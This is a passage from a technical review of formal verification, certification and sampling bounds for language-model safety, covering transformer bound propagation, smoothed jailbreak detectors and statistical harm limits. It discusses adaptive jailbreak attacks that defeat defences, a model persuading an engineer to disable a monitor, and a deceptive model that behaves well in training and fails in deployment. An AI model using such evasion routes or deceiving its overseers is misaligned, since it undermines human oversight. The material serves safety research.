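The argument over synthetic DNA shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on the property chosen. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Dickson took this to require simulating a virus in an entire human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was near the limit of what researchers could do. Another commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the later paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives narrower examples, such as machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

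Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes a property that is easier to check. A verifier would compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. This check works like a convex relaxation. It would be sound if the underlying models were right, but it would sometimes reject harmless designs, including some useful gene therapies. It also covers only viral infection, and not another harm Dickson had mentioned, in which someone inserts a dangerous sequence directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool.

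Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, described a simpler scheme in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the synthesis machine makes only those. A gatekeeper can check this perfectly by looking up each sequence. But the board now decides what is safe, and the proof shows only that the machine makes only sequences on the list.

Ammann replies more broadly that a world model can be sound without being exact. A statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Developers could also watch for observations that contradict the world model and switch to a cautious backup system when they see one. Both ideas are sensible, and they answer Dickson's complaint that a guarantee would need complete data about the starting state of the world. They help most with systems that people already understand well, such as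 electrical grids.

The two sides disagree less about language models than their titles suggest. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the weights of even a small language model are completely intractable to reason about, and that a world model only moves the problem elsewhere. Ammann largely agrees about the weights and does not seek guarantees about large models themselves. Ammann also thinks the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. Omohundro's reason for using gatekeepers is that bounding the behaviour of systems like transformers is unlikely to be practical.

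In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds was still frustrated that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of frontier AI when they explain why the work matters. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the main paper was less than a year old. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope is harder to dismiss, because a proof that a power grid stays stable, though valuable, doesn't limit what a chatbot can persuade an engineer to do.

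The largest public programme in this area, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. ARIA had planned to fund specialised AI that would work within the framework. In November 2025, its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general models were improving too quickly for this to remain worthwhile. The agency moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As AI makes proofs easier to find, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully.

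ARIA's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control. Developers could apply the same approach to oversight by putting a monitor behind verified software and proving that no command from the model can switch it off without valid credentials. This property is precise and holds for every prompt, but it is narrower than the claim that the model never helps anyone disable the monitor. The model could still persuade someone who has the credentials to use them.

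## Bounding a transformer at the scale of a language model

Once developers have chosen a property that a verifier can handle, such as an upper limit on an internal probe's output for every prompt in a defined input set, they still have to compute the bound. The procedure is the same as for an image classifier, but the operations inside a transformer are harder to enclose than ReLU, and language models are far larger than the networks usually verified.

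### What attention adds

A transformer keeps a list of activations for every token in the text, and its attention heads move information between positions. To update one token, a head computes a query q for that token, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every token j that it can read. All three are linear functions of the activations. The head then computes

score: sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d

weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (sum over l of exp(sₗ))

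output: sum over j of aⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query. The formula for the weights, called softmax, makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.

In an ordinary ReLU network, a verifier only has to multiply uncertain activations by fixed weights, but in attention it has to multiply uncertain quantities by each other, first the query by the keys and then the attention weights by the values.

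Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear bound propagation to these products in 2020. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, restate their method and improve on it. Take one entry of the query, between q_L and q_U, and one entry of a key, between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k_U − k can be negative, so their product can't be either. Rearranging gives

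qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U.

The right-hand side is a flat plane, so the verifier can carry on backwards towards the input as usual.

The plane can be very loose. Let q = x1 + x2 and k = x1 − x2, the inputs to the hidden units of the two-unit network. Both lie between −2 and 2. Their product is x1² − x2², which is never more than 1. The plane gives an upper bound of 2q − 2k + 4 = 4·x2 + 4, which reaches 8. Plain interval arithmetic gives 4 with less computation, so the linear bound is worse here.

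Starting from q_U − q and k − k_L instead gives a second plane, 4 − 4·x2 in this example. Taking the smaller of the two planes at each point gives a better bound than either alone, but it isn't linear. Liu and colleagues observe that it can be written with a ReLU, because the smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). Verifiers can already relax a ReLU with an adjustable slope. Adjusting the slope mixes the two planes, and an equal mix brings the bound down to 4. On ten sentiment classifiers, including a compressed language model called TinyBERT, their method was more precise than the 2020 one on most of 1,400 problems, but slower.

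No mix of these planes can go below 4, because both equal 4 when x2 = 0. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the planes by describing activations as polynomials in the input changes. This method would keep the product as x1² − x2² and bound each term separately. Since x1² is at most 1 and −x2² is at most 0, the bound is 1, which is exact. But multiplying two long polynomials produces many terms, so the method has to merge the smaller ones into an error term.

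A verifier can bound softmax more tightly by using the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, between 0.15 and 0.45, and between 0.25 and 0.35. If the verifier treats them separately, it can't rule out that the second weight exceeds the first. But the first is at least 0.4 and the third is at least 0.25, which leaves at most 0.35 for the second. The third is also at most 0.35, so the first token always gets the most attention.

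Transformers also normalise their activations, usually by subtracting the mean of a position's activations and dividing by their standard deviation. If the computed lower limit on the standard deviation is close to zero, the upper limit on the result becomes enormous. Zhang and colleagues found that intervals passed through this step in a small model, BERT-tiny, had widths of around 10^15. Before any learned rescaling, n normalised activations have a mean of zero and their squares add up to at most n, so none can exceed √(n − 1). Applying this limit, which is about 64 for 4,096 activations, keeps the bounds from becoming enormous. But a typical normalised activation has a size of about 1, so the limit alone is too loose to prove much.

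### How large the verified transformers are

The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers deliberately kept them shallow, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. Another benchmark contains image generators, some built with vision transformers, that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

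Zhang and colleagues studied a much larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They tried to determine whether its most likely next token would stay the same if every number in the prompt's embeddings changed by a small amount.

| Largest change per number | Reported as certified | Attack found no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
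| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each row covers 50 prompts, at about 22 seconds per prompt. The certificates are not proofs, because part of the calculation relies on sampling. For all but the 20 most likely tokens, the researchers used 20 random changes to the embeddings to estimate how far the final activations could move, then doubled the estimate for safety. They first multiplied by 1.5, but an attack broke two of the certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors and lowered the last certified figure from 54% to 40%. A safety factor chosen this way protects against the attacks the researchers tried, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is wide enough.

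They also asked whether attention heads in GPT-2's first layer would keep enough of their attention on a particular token. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified 85% of cases, but attacks left only 45% intact. A sound verifier can't certify a case that an attack breaks, so either many of these certificates are false or the two figures measure different things.

The input set also has limited use because it contains only one real prompt, which anyone can check by running the model once. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the infinitely many other points in the set are altered embeddings that match no real text. A proof that covered even one different token would need a radius at least 14 times as large.

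Their tests of individual attention heads show how quickly the bounds loosen. The table gives the share of cases in which the token receiving the most attention stays the same.

| Model and layer | Radius | Attack found no failure | Polynomials | Intervals | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
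| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

CROWN does worse than intervals for much the same reason as in the example with x1 and x2. A score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 products. CROWN relaxes each product separately, while this version of the interval method combines the query and key weights so that many terms cancel before it computes a bound. The polynomial method almost matches the attack in the first layer but falls 30 points behind in the second. On GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2, the second-layer test took about 45 minutes per prompt instead of 22 seconds.

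The second-layer figures also depend on a sampled error estimate. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a guaranteed limit on this error, and they compared it with the sampled estimate on a tiny four-layer transformer. At a radius of 0.005, the guaranteed limits on the error entering the second, third and fourth layers were about 1.2, 11 and 125, while the sampled estimates were all below 0.07. If the guaranteed limit kept growing tenfold per layer, it would reach about 100 billion after 12 layers.

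### Memory and time

Linear bound propagation has to store a coefficient for every input number that might affect the unit it is bounding. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token, and suppose the verifier wants upper limits on 4,096 units at one position. It needs

4,096 × 1,000 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 billion coefficients.

At four bytes each, they take up about 67 GB. The lower limits need another 67 GB, for a total of 134 GB. Bounding all 1,000 positions at once would take 134 TB per layer. By comparison, the α,β-CROWN team's graphics card in the 2026 competition had 24 GB.

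The verifier doesn't have to hold all the coefficients in memory at once. The coefficients for one unit don't depend on those for other units in the same layer, so the verifier can bound a few units at a time or send different units to different processors. A single linear property of the output needs only about 16 MB of coefficients. Bounding the hidden units takes most of the computing resources.

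These calculations are slow but perhaps feasible. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer computes about half a billion attention scores for a 1,000-token prompt, and each score needs an upper and a lower limit. If each limit took a twentieth of a second, one processor would need about 20 months and 1,000 processors would need about 14 hours. Other hidden units would add to the total. A large AI company could afford this for an important proof, provided the final bound was tight enough to be useful.

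Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting verification between two graphics processors. One, called tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per processor. But it used intervals for some hidden units to avoid sending more data between processors, which loosened the bounds by hundreds in a six-layer network. With two layers, the bounds almost exactly matched those from a single processor, and in one four-layer network they differed by only about 2.5.

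The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the weights. Each of the two processors stores half of them, and they assemble one full layer at a time as needed. This reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% and produced bit-for-bit identical bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used it with branch and bound to complete a proof for an image classifier, though in that case the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

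Sharding the weights would help much less with a language model, because a weight matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 others takes up 67 MB, a thousandth of the space needed for the coefficients in the example above. The verifier would have to divide the coefficients across processors instead, while keeping the tighter limits. This is mathematically possible, but it would require more communication between processors and a good deal of engineering.

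### When the output becomes the next input

Each token a chatbot writes becomes part of its next input, so a verifier also has to follow the possible continuations. There is only one continuation if the verifier can prove at each step that the next token is the same for every prompt in the input set. If two tokens remain possible at each step, a 100-token answer has 2^100 continuations, or about 10^30. A verifier could merge these cases into one enclosure, but the enclosure would have to contain the embeddings of quite different words.

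Random sampling causes the same kind of branching, even for a single fixed prompt. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) follow only the most likely continuations. At each step, their program keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or until it has kept a fixed number, such as three. It sends all other tokens to a single end state that it doesn't examine further. A standard program for checking probabilistic systems then calculates how likely the examined texts are to have some property, such as biased wording.

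The unexamined part grows quickly with the length of the text. If the program keeps 90% of the probability at each step, it covers 35% of the probability after ten tokens and 12% after 20. With three choices per step, it has to examine about 59,000 texts of ten tokens or 3.5 billion of 20. Even if none of the examined ten-token texts is harmful, the chance of a harmful continuation could be as high as 65%. Gross and colleagues can calculate exact probabilities within the part they examine, which may be useful for comparing models, but for rare catastrophes the unexamined part matters most.

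### Certifying a small classifier beside the model

A small classifier that reads the same prompt as the language model is much easier to certify. The 1,080 text-classifier problems in the 2026 competition are an example. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers rewrote sentences without changing their meaning, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier then proved that a network with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any new wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

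Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies a classifier that reads a comment one token at a time and decides whether it is toxic. The classifier keeps a list of numbers called its state, x, and updates it with

xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ,

where uₜ is the embedding of the next token and A and B are matrices. Its output is a linear function of the final state and the last embedding. The input set allows every number in every embedding to change by up to δ, and the verifier tracks a box around the possible states.

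Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and define ‖B‖ in the same way. If ‖A‖ is below 1, each update shrinks the old uncertainty before adding more, and the half-width of the box never exceeds δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖). With δ = 0.01, ‖B‖ = 1 and ‖A‖ = 0.9, that limit is 0.1 for text of any length. If ‖A‖ were 1.1, the bound would reach almost 1,400 after 100 tokens. Thapliyal added a penalty to training whenever ‖A‖ exceeded 1, which raised the share of certified examples from 41% to 59%.

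Thapliyal describes the box calculation as exact because the system is linear. That is wrong in general, although the bounds are still sound. Suppose δ = 1, B leaves the embedding unchanged, and

A = 0.45 × [1, 1; 1, −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Then ‖A‖ = 0.9, and the half-width of the box approaches 10. But applying A twice simply multiplies the state by 0.405, because the cross terms cancel. The true half-width approaches (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.405), or about 3.2. The box is three times too wide because each step forgets how the two numbers in the state are related, just as intervals did in the two-unit network.

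The condition on ‖A‖ is also stricter than necessary. If 0.6 replaces 0.45, then ‖A‖ = 1.2 and the box grows forever, but the true half-width still levels off at about 7.9. The verifier can get the exact answer by writing the final output as one linear function of all the embeddings and adding up the absolute values of its coefficients. Some of the improvement from 41% to 59% may therefore come from making the classifier suit the box calculation rather than from making it more robust.

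Thapliyal also trained a larger detector for jailbreak prompts, to which the proof does not apply. It caught about 99% of harmful prompts on two tests that it had not trained on. A logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the average token embedding, did as well or better on every measure. The regression is also easier to certify, although Thapliyal argues that the detector's advantage is formal certification, which no simple probe provides. If no embedding coordinate moves by more than δ, the average can't move by more than δ in any coordinate either, so the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights, an exact bound that takes one line to compute.

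### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose verifying a weighted automaton in place of the language model. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a weight on every move between them. It scores a text by multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding up the results. Computer scientists already have methods for comparing and checking automata, which could be used here if the automaton approximates the language model well enough.

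The method starts with a transformer that has a single attention layer and rewrites attention as a running calculation. As each token arrives, the calculation updates the sum of the exponentiated scores and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentiated scores. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the attention output. Each position has a new query, so the calculation has to begin again from the first token for each position.

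The second step builds the automaton from a large table. Each row stands for the beginning of a text, each column for an ending, and each entry is the model's output on the two joined. If the complete, infinite table has rank r, meaning that r of its rows are enough to reconstruct all the others, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model exactly. Agarwal and colleagues cut the table off at a chosen length and keep only its most important patterns.

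Even a short cutoff is impractical with a real vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10^10 beginnings of up to two tokens and as many endings, so the table has about 10^20 entries. The construction fills the table by running the model, so it is subject to the paper's own lower bound, under which a verifier that can't examine the weights may have to try essentially every input.

Agarwal and colleagues also give a statistical test of whether a model's texts have nearly the same distribution as a given automaton's. The test could be useful for checking ordinary behaviour, but it would not rule out a rare trigger, because the two distributions can agree to within 1% even if the model misbehaves on one text in a million.

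### What faster hardware would not change

More processors would solve the memory problem and shorten the wait for a bound, but they would help much less with branch and bound. Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so a thousand times as much computing power handles only about ten more neurons in the worst case. If the error grows tenfold per layer, shrinking the input set's radius by a factor of a thousand allows only three more layers. Covering the original set with boxes that small is infeasible, because an eight-token prompt in GPT-2 has 6,144 embedding coordinates, and splitting each coordinate's range in two would already give 2^6144 boxes.

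Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that finding the worst output of a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the query can vary and each token's activations lie in a box. The number of tokens is fixed, so the difficulty comes from the number of coordinates. Even approximating the answer is hard once the scores can move by more than a certain amount. Ataei attributes the hardness to the product of the query and the keys, since the exact answer takes polynomial time when the query is fixed.

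As with ReLU networks, this result is about the worst case, and trained models may be easier. Ataei built a relaxation that keeps the query, keys and values together, using a matrix of products much like the semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks. Halving the radius cuts the relaxation's error to about a quarter, but only halves the error of simple interval bounds. In every test, across all 144 heads of GPT-2, its bounds were tighter than CROWN's and α-CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

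Better relaxations might therefore achieve more than better hardware, at least for one head. Part of CROWN's error comes from bounding each operation separately and adding up the worst cases, even when no single input could cause them all. Ataei proved that every method of this kind incurs such an error, whichever slopes it uses. A joint relaxation of the whole model would avoid this error, but it would have to cover millions of operations at once, and Mao and colleagues' results on ReLU networks suggest that leaving out even a few layers can make the bound loose again.

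Real text offers one advantage over continuous embeddings, since each position can hold only a limited number of tokens. Ataei shows that the worst case for one head is exactly computable when each position has its own list of allowed tokens. Let hⱼ be the part of token j's value that matters for the property. The head's output exceeds a threshold t exactly when

sum over j of exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − t) > 0.

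Once the verifier fixes the query token, each term in this sum depends on only one other token, so the verifier can pick the worst token at each position separately and add up the results. It repeats this for every possible query token. With 1,000 positions and 100 allowed tokens at each, there are 10^2000 possible prompts, but the verifier computes only about 10 million terms for each threshold.

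The method requires the choices at different positions to be independent, which they are when a head in the first layer reads the tokens directly. After that layer, the activations at each position depend on many earlier tokens, so the verifier can no longer choose the activations one position at a time.

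## Settling for a weaker guarantee: smoothing, sampling and partial proofs

Deterministic relaxations are still too loose to prove much about a full-size language model. Researchers can prove a weaker guarantee if they accept a small chance of error, or limit the claim to one prompt or to an average. They can also estimate without proving anything. The last column of the table matters most for safety, because attackers choose their own prompts.

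| Method | Models it has covered | What it gives | If an attacker chooses the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | GPT-4o, as a safety detector | A limit on how far small edits can move an average, with 99% confidence | Holds for a few changed tokens |
| Sampling | Any model people can run | An upper limit on the harm rate, at a chosen confidence | Fails for prompts outside the test |
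| Tree search | Phi-4 and small Llama models | A proven lower limit on the harm rate | Proves danger, never safety |
| Compact proofs | One-layer transformers | A proven lower limit on average accuracy | Holds only for inputs the proof covers |
| Low-probability estimation | Transformers with up to four layers | An estimate without a proof | Fails |

### Averaging over random changes to the prompt

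Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the results. The average changes slowly as the input changes, even if the model's own output changes abruptly, so a small edit can move the average only a limited amount. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works on models of any size.

It was first used on images. If a classifier gives the right label to a share p_A of copies with normally distributed noise of size σ, a result by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues from 2019 shows that an attacker who moves the image a distance d can reduce that share to no less than

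Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99%, the right label keeps a majority for any change shorter than about 0.58.

Nobody can add a small number to a word, so for text the noise has to replace tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, smooth a safety detector, which is a language model with instructions to decide whether a request is harmful. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability β, and an attacker has changed d tokens. With probability β^d the noise masks every changed token, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen with the original prompt. The share of noisy copies that it flags therefore satisfies

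share after the attack ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, β^d is 0.01. If the detector flags 99.9% of noisy copies of the original request, it must still flag at least 0.9% of the copies after any two-token edit. The bound is also a relaxation, because it assumes the worst possible detector among those that flag 99.9% of the original's noisy copies. Chen and colleagues also use noise that replaces tokens with random ones. The calculation is longer, but the bound is almost the same when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

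They tested 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each. With random swaps at β = 0.1, the smoothed GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02, so the certificate held for about two token changes anywhere in the request. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 1.54. It rose to 6.41 in a more restricted setting, where they added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of the request and applied noise at β = 0.25 only after the tenth token. That certificate covers substitutions within the noisy region, but not extra text of any length.

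A radius of two tokens is small, but a detector with a much larger radius would have to flag some requests that were no longer harmful. By the researchers' annotation, an attacker could change only 2.12 tokens on average before a further change might remove the harmful meaning.

The low threshold is a bigger problem. The certificate counts a request as detected if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or 46 in a million. At that rate, a defender would need to run the detector on about 100,000 copies of every prompt to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flag. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero. Under the formula for masking with β = 0.1, changing a single token can lower the guaranteed share of flagged copies by 90 percentage points, so even a perfect detector would only just reach 10%. They chose the low threshold by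 checking ordinary prompts, but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set.

More noise increases the radius but destroys information. In the restricted setting, β = 1 gives an infinite radius because the noise replaces everything after the first ten tokens, so neither the attacker's text nor the user's text there has any effect.

The results for defences without smoothing help explain why anyone would accept such a narrow certificate. Chen and colleagues attacked four non-random defences, including a filter for unnatural text and extra safety instructions, on three open models, searching for harmful prompts against the whole defended system. In 11 of the 12 combinations of defence and model, the model refused none of the 50 requests, and in the other it refused 2%. Some of the same defences had looked excellent against attack text optimised on the undefended model. Llama-3-8B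 with the text filter, for instance, had refused every request.

Randomised defences still scored between 62% and 88% against the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues think these scores are far too high, because randomness makes the search harder without removing the bad prompts. The scores also can't be compared directly with the certified radii, because a score measures how often a chatbot's answer contains a refusal phrase under one attack, while a radius measures how many token changes a detector provably withstands. The certificate holds against an attacker who knows everything about the detector, but rewording a request usually changes far more than two tokens.

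### What the SmoothLLM certificate assumes

SmoothLLM, a defence that Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. Its original certificate gives the probability of blocking an attack, assuming that the attacker's added text stops working whenever at least k of its characters change.

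In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not reach zero. In one case, the fitted curve levelled off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In their worked example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten noisy copies are enough to block an attack at least 95% of the time.

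The weaker assumption is more realistic, but it still comes from measurements of known attacks. The measured success rate also seems to be an average over many attack prompts, whereas the formula is valid only if ε holds for the particular prompt. If one attack in 20 survived every change and the others survived none, the average would be 5%, but no amount of voting would stop that one attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the noise. An attacker who searched for text that survives random changes could make the assumption false, and the certificate would no longer apply.

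Chen and colleagues use a knapsack-style calculation that needs no assumption about the attack. For a GPT-4o detector with SmoothLLM's character noise, it gives an average radius of 3.84 characters, which is shorter than a typical English word.

### What a clean sample proves

A simpler test is to run a model on the same prompt many times and have a judge check every answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard statistical interval from 1934, the Clopper–Pearson interval. If none of n independent answers is harmful, the two-sided interval with confidence 1 − α puts the probability of harm below

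1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

For 10,000 clean answers and 99% confidence, the limit is about 0.053%. A service that received this prompt a million times could still give about 530 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about 5.3 billion clean answers.

The limit applies only to that prompt and that sampling procedure. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at a temperature of 1, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Answers also count as harmful only if the judge flags them. Developers can also sample the prompts, for instance from records of ordinary use, and the same formula then gives a limit on the average harm rate over that kind of use. It gives no protection against an attacker who writes prompts unlike those in the records.

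Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* estimates the chance of at least one failure in n deployment steps, after m training steps without a failure, as n/(m + n + 1), assuming a uniform prior. If m and n are both 10,000, this is about 50%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is more pessimistic. After 10,000 steps without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.053%, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 steps is 99.5%.

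Hubinger's formula assumes that training and deployment steps are independent draws from the same distribution, which is false for a deceptive model that can recognise training. Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that can't tell the two apart and so misbehaves at random. If it behaves well at each step with probability q, the chance that it passes all m training steps and then fails during the n deployment steps is q^m(1 − q^n). If it chooses q to maximise this chance and passes training, it fails in deployment with probability n/(m + n), almost the same as under the uniform prior. So the formula depends little on the model being honest, provided that the model can't tell training from deployment. An attacker who chooses the inputs also breaks the assumption, even if the model is not deceptive.

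### Proving that harm is possible

When a model rarely produces harmful answers, sampling usually finds none, so its lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. Nazeri and colleagues compute a better lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers, where each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 already make an answer harmful, every continuation is harmful too, and the model produces harm with a probability of at least 0.001. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches gives a lower bound that is certain, unlike a statistical interval.

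To find these branches, Nazeri and colleagues compute a direction by subtracting a model's average activations over 64 harmless answers from its average over 64 harmful ones. They then explore branches that are both likely and close to that direction. A poor direction wastes computation but cannot make the bound false, just as a badly chosen slope in α-CROWN loosens a bound without invalidating it.

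Runs with a budget of only 1,000 tokens usually gave non-zero bounds for Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling gave zero with the same budget, which is not surprising because the upper limit of 26% reported for many of the Phi-4 runs corresponds to only about 12 answers. In three of the four experiments, an answer also counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. One answer that warned against hacking counted because it named Scapy, a general-purpose networking library.

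A lower bound like this can prove danger but not safety, because a low value may only mean that the search missed the harmful branches. An upper bound would require examining nearly all the probability, and the unexamined part grows quickly with length, as the calculations based on Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb showed. A harm probability of 10⁻³⁴ also has no practical importance in itself. The harmful answers that the search finds may be more useful than the numbers, because developers could use them in further training. In one experiment, the search found an odd, improbable token that consistently led to such answers.

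Rico Angell and colleagues have a related method for a single prompt, according to a summary in Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect its answers, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would give them. This takes far fewer samples than running the original model, but the estimate can be too high or too low.

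### Short proofs from an understanding of the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network carries out its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this understanding to shorten proofs. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run each network on all of them and found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

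They found that inside the networks, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and that the head copies what it attends to. If the largest number is one more than each of the other three, it gets about 53% of the attention. They also proved that a network is right on an input with four different numbers if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, so the proof has to check only the simpler inputs.

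| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume whatever would hurt accuracy most. Convex relaxations are sound because they make the same kind of worst-case assumption, which can also make their bounds loose. When Gross, Agrawal and colleagues replaced each of four matrices with a simple approximation, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. That would be a serious obstacle for proofs about language models, which combine many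 more matrices than these networks do.

The theorem bounds average accuracy over all inputs. A bound of 95.3% leaves roughly 790,000 inputs without a proof, and an attacker could pick any of them. The calculation establishes which inputs it covers, so developers could in principle reject the others if coverage is easy to check.

Other researchers have since applied the method to different small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. The proven accuracy is close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of these networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs mainly as a test of explanations, because a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*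 (2026) also seeks provable guarantees, but for automated circuit discovery, which finds the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

### Estimating what sampling would never see

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that researchers could avoid compounding errors by estimating what the unexplained parts typically do, instead of assuming the worst. ARC has pursued this idea as low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model shows some behaviour on inputs from a specified distribution when the behaviour is too rare to appear in a sample.

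Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating the probability that a particular token is a model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

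Two of the methods use importance sampling, which samples the rare event more often and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a behaviour occurs only when a prompt ends with a word that appears there once in a million prompts. Researchers can put that word at the end of half their test prompts and count each occurrence of the behaviour as two millionths, which gives the right average of one in a million. But they first have to find the word, which is as hard as finding an attack.

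The other two methods extrapolate from activations. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any run, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. In the two-unit network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are uncorrelated when x1 and x2 are uniform and independent. An estimator that treated the sum and difference as independent would combine a sum near 2 from one input with a difference near 2 from another, and would estimate that about 1.3% of inputs violate y ≤ 2.5, although none do. The same impossible combination caused the latent adversary's false alarm.

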